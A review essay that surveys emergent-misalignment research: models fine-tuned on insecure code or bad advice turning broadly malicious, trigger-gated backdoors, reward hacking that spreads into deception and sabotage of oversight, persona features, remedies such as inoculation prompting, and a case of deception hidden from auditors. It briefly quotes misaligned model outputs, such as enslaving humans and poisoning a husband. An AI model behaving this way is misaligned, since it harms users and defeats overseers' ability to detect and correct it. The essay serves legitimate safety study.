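Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues had been studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts how they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. When asked to rate itself, the fine-tuned model gave its code 15 out of 100 for security and itself 40 out of 100 for alignment.

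After seeing the low alignment score, the team asked the model ordinary questions. It said that AI should enslave humans, and it advised someone tired of her husband to bake him muffins containing antifreeze. On a small set of selected questions, it gave clearly misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time. On a larger set the figure was 5.9 per cent, while the original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the team picked the smaller set afterwards for its interesting answers but fixed the larger set in advance. The 5.9 per cent figure is therefore the fairer measure.

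The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes control experiments that narrowed down the cause. A model trained on secure answers to the same requests showed no misalignment. Neither did one trained on the insecure answers after the team rewrote the requests to ask for insecure code for educational purposes. So the flawed code wasn't enough by itself, and what it implied about its author also mattered. A model trained on only 500 different examples showed little misalignment. When the training data included insecure answers only after a trigger, the model misbehaved only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

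Before publishing, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising they would find a range of possible experimental results. The researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the anti-human statements. The team didn't ask for forecasts, but the ratings suggest that few of these researchers would have predicted the results. There was no earlier trend to extrapolate, and nobody had described a mechanism that would produce the effect.

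### How the rate varies

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They trained separate versions of each model on secure and insecure code, using two random seeds, and checked whether the insecure version was significantly worse both times. This was true only of Qwen3-235B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1. Across all the models, including GPT-4o, the correlation between model size and the severity of the effect was 0.67.

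Models below 200 billion parameters can also become misaligned, because the effect depends on the data as well as on model size. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained four models with between 7 billion and 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal and security answers. Between 17 and 35 per cent of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Turner and colleagues had earlier reached 40 per cent with a 14-billion-parameter model whose answers were almost always coherent.

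*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports similar results from wrong advice in eight fields, including health, car maintenance and maths. All eight datasets caused more misalignment than insecure code did, and subtle errors caused slightly more than absurd ones. The team also trained on mixtures of good and bad answers, 6,000 in total. Misalignment was visible when a quarter of the health answers were bad, while for code it took up to three-quarters.

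Far fewer bad examples are enough if they aren't mixed with good ones. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on 5 per cent of a bad-advice dataset produced about the same rate of misaligned answers as training on all of it, though training on 1 per cent did not. Some examples also have more effect than others. A model trained on wrong career advice gave misaligned answers about 45 per cent of the time. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered this to about 40 per cent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 per cent.

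These results identify risk factors, but they don't yet give developers a law they could apply to a new model and dataset. The data that barely affected most open models in one experiment seriously affected GPT-4o in another, and nobody has a formula that covers both results.

### When misalignment appears in training

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) made the change easier to follow by using a very simple form of fine-tuning. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + uvᵀ and adjusts only u and v, which are lists of numbers. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, training adjusts 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), the direction responsible for misalignment formed within a narrow window of training steps. The same paper cites work by Arnold and Lörch in which the size of the gradient peaked well before the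 model's behaviour changed. That peak might serve as a warning that requires no knowledge of circuits.

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that by step 8 of 40, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93 per cent of what it would learn about writing insecure code, with no significant misalignment. Its alignment then fell sharply. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early would have avoided detectable misalignment and kept at least 90 per cent of the skill. But the last safe checkpoint ranged from step 8 to step 36, so a developer would have to test for misalignment during training to know when to stop.

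*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found a more gradual change, with misalignment usually increasing steadily as the loss on the training data fell. Changing the learning-rate schedule didn't make models clearly better aligned at the same training loss. The two results are compatible if a model's score on the task levels off before its loss does. Whether the change looks sudden depends partly on what researchers plot it against, as with emergent abilities.

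### Persona features and a shared direction

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from its middle layer. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and ranked 2.1 million features by how much their average activation rose. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and selected the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

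The strongest of the ten features was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others were related to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers.

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters from its original training text, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a bad character, which makes the advice more probable and lowers the loss. The model then also shows that character's other habits. Some reasoning models rewarded for wrong answers referred to a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

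Soligo and colleagues (2025) found a similar direction without an autoencoder, by comparing a misaligned model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Steering a normal model with this direction made it misaligned. Removing the same direction from models trained on other datasets made them better aligned. This would be unlikely if each dataset had created a separate fault. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), the group later argued that models learn to be bad in general because the optimiser finds this solution more easily than one limited to the training task.

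Vetter and colleagues repeated the feature search in their four open models and compared the features they selected by meaning with features drawn at random from the same lists. About a fifth of the selected features could cause misalignment, while the random ones almost never did. One feature in Gemma 3 27B raised the misalignment rate to 62 per cent, compared with at most 35 per cent from fine-tuning. However, in two of the four models, the feature that was best at causing misalignment did not reliably remove it, so a feature that can produce a behaviour is not necessarily the one that fine-tuning used.

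Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the relevant directions in a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the model on identical answers twice, first describing the speaker as reckless and then describing the same speaker as careful. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions that were largely the same across four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the identified directions to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent.

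This is good evidence that fine-tuning draws on something already in the model. It gives weaker support for removing the directions as a remedy, because doing so also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, and a developer wants to prevent the side effect without losing that behaviour.

### Whether the internal signal came first

Most of this work explains a failure that people had already seen. Wang and colleagues' experiments with mixtures of good and bad data test whether the failure can also be detected from a model's internals before it shows in the answers. When 5 per cent of the examples were bad (300 of 6,000), the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active, but sampled answers still scored 0 per cent for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared only in mixtures with more bad data, by 25 per cent (1,500 examples) for health and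 75 per cent (4,500) for code.

The feature therefore responded to amounts of bad data that the ordinary test missed. But the team had chosen it by studying models that were already misaligned, much as Nanda and colleagues could track their network's addition circuit only after studying the finished network. Each mixture was also used to train a separate model, and nobody showed that the models trained on 5 per cent bad data would ever misbehave. The feature's response was a warning that more data of the same kind would be dangerous. A graded test of outputs, such as the probability the model gives to a misaligned answer, might have given the same warning.

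In a more encouraging case, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on programming tests. The model scored 0 per cent on the main misalignment test, yet the toxic persona feature was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions. Other tests then showed that the cheating model was more likely to deceive users about tools it didn't have and to remove safety checks. The feature's higher activity was a sign of a problem that the main test had missed, although the researchers needed the further tests to identify it.

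Wang and colleagues also ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the questions that reveal misalignment. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. Someone reading the descriptions of those 100 features might well have become suspicious, but the team did not test whether a person who had never heard of emergent misalignment would pick out these four.

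Other methods are meant to give a warning before fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring how strongly a training dataset points along directions for traits such as "evil", so that developers can reject it before use. Zhang and colleagues used a model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning to predict its alignment scores afterwards. Their predictions accounted for 20 to 50 per cent of the variation between questions.

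Nadaf used the first training step to predict how far the model would shift towards misaligned answers on each question. The predictions had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual shifts, even 375 steps later. Most of this correlation reflected how easily the answers to each question move under any training, so the prediction doesn't identify dangerous data. In sampled answers, the model trained on insecure code was no more misaligned than the one trained on the educational version, and if anything slightly less.

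### Misalignment from cheating in training

Few developers would train a model on thousands of insecure answers by accident. Reward hacking is a more likely cause of emergent misalignment, since models can discover it during reinforcement learning. In late 2025 Anthropic gave a pretrained model hints about how to exploit its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that learning to cheat also led to deception and sabotage. Training built this wider misbehaviour into the model, unlike the cheating that Vaid's agents picked up from each other's work with no change to their parameters.

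OpenAI had seen a milder effect in a version of o3-mini that learned to cheat on about 80 per cent of programming tasks. The model became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. It never gave the openly malicious answers that training on insecure code had produced, so a developer who tested only for such answers would have missed the change.

Anthropic found that strict instructions not to cheat, given during training, made sabotage and lying more likely. Inoculation prompting instead adds a training instruction that requests or permits the unwanted behaviour, and leaves the instruction out when the model goes into use. Schreiber and Goldstein report that, in work by Tan and colleagues, this cut emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20 per cent to 3 per cent. Azarbal and colleagues used a version of it during reinforcement learning to reduce reward hacking. Anthropic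 warns that it can be hard to predict which instruction will work, and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect.

Developers can also retrain a misaligned model on good examples. Wang and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's misalignment score to 0.1 per cent with just 120 secure-code answers. The same number of correct health answers reduced it to 0.5 per cent, even though the harmful training had been about code.

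After such remedies, a model can pass general tests for misalignment and still misbehave on prompts that resemble its original training. *Knowingly Wrong* describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) in which this happened with three remedies: diluting the bad data, retraining on harmless data, and inoculation prompting. A developer therefore has to test a repaired model in the setting where it learned to misbehave, which requires knowing what that setting was.

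### The persona selection model

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* uses characters to interpret particular features. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) use them to explain AI assistants in general, while noting that others had proposed the main ideas earlier. In their account, a language model first learns to simulate the people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text, and later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, that users mostly interact with. The account describes AI assistants in terms of traits, goals and beliefs, without fitting constants or tracing circuits.

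To predict the effect of a training example, one asks what sort of character would give that answer to that request. Training should make the Assistant more like that character. Suppose the odds that the Assistant is malicious start at 1 to 1,000, and that a malicious programmer leaves an undisclosed flaw in half of all answers, while an honest one does so in 5 per cent. Each flawed answer multiplies the odds by ten, so three make them even. If the user asked for the flaw, both programmers would supply it, so the odds would not change. This explains why the educational version of the insecure-code data was harmless, and why inoculation prompting works.

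Taken literally, the calculation predicts far more misalignment than was observed. After 6,000 examples the model should be certain that the Assistant is malicious, yet GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only a fifth of the time, even on the questions that elicited them most often. Part of this gap may exist because careless or sarcastic characters would also write flawed code. Marks and colleagues themselves consider the claim that fine-tuning is only updating on evidence too strong.

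The account also predicts that if a company trains a model to falsely deny knowing its confidential instructions, the Assistant will become more willing to lie in general. Training it to say that it can't reveal them should avoid this. Training on stories about well-behaved AI should also improve the Assistant, and *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* reports that adding synthetic documents of this kind cut misaligned behaviour from 45 per cent to 9 per cent. Like most of Marks and colleagues' evidence, that result came out before their account, so it supports the account but wasn't predicted in advance.

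Nadaf also reports a more demanding test, in which a fixed number of bad examples was spread over four fields. If bad examples count as evidence about character, this should increase misalignment more than keeping them all in one field. If misalignment is just a by-product of adjusting weights for a narrow task, spreading the examples should not have this effect. Spreading them did increase misalignment, by more than combining separately trained weight changes or adding variety to the data could explain.

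Studies of activations support the claim that models learn characters before assistant training. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in models without assistant training, where it represents helpful, professional people. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that probes detect emotional content equally well before and after assistant training.

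### Where the persona account may fail

A rival explanation is that fine-tuning only removes inhibitions. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues this after retraining GPT-4o on the same insecure code. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model talked about making kindness mandatory. Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that better-aligned models deteriorated more also fits a loss of earlier safety training. But in the original experiments, models trained to comply with harmful requests gave far fewer malicious answers to innocent questions than models trained on insecure code did. Wang and colleagues also produced the full effect in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so losing it can't be the whole explanation.

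Text written by people poses a different problem. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains and domination. Training on these stories did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on AI-written questions and answers based on the same material did. The persona account can accommodate this, because an answer given in the Assistant's place is stronger evidence about the Assistant's character than a story about a villain. The account has more trouble with a result from Zhang and colleagues, who trained models on people's answers to chemistry questions. Even the most upvoted answers caused some misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones, and it is hard to see what bad character the upvoted answers would suggest.

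Some behaviour also seems to come from outside the Assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a task the model likes and one it strongly dislikes. The model completed the user's sentence with the outcome it preferred in 88 per cent of cases and with the outcome it disliked in 1 per cent. The version without assistant training typically produced the two outcomes about equally often. A pure simulator would have no reason to favour either side. The Assistant's preferences may have leaked into other text, or the model may have acquired preferences of its own.

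How much of a model's behavior originates outside the Assistant character matters for detecting deception. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to make Alice lie, or it could switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob really doesn't know about those Olympics, so an auditor looking for internal signs of a lying character would find none, even though the system as a whole still deceives the user.

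Marks and colleagues did not find that the account became less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning, but they think it could become less useful as such training grows. One reader, commenting on *The persona selection model*, pointed to a forecast in which large amounts of reinforcement learning distort the model's existing character instead of replacing it with another. Features learned from villains in ordinary text might then be a poor guide to the distorted character.
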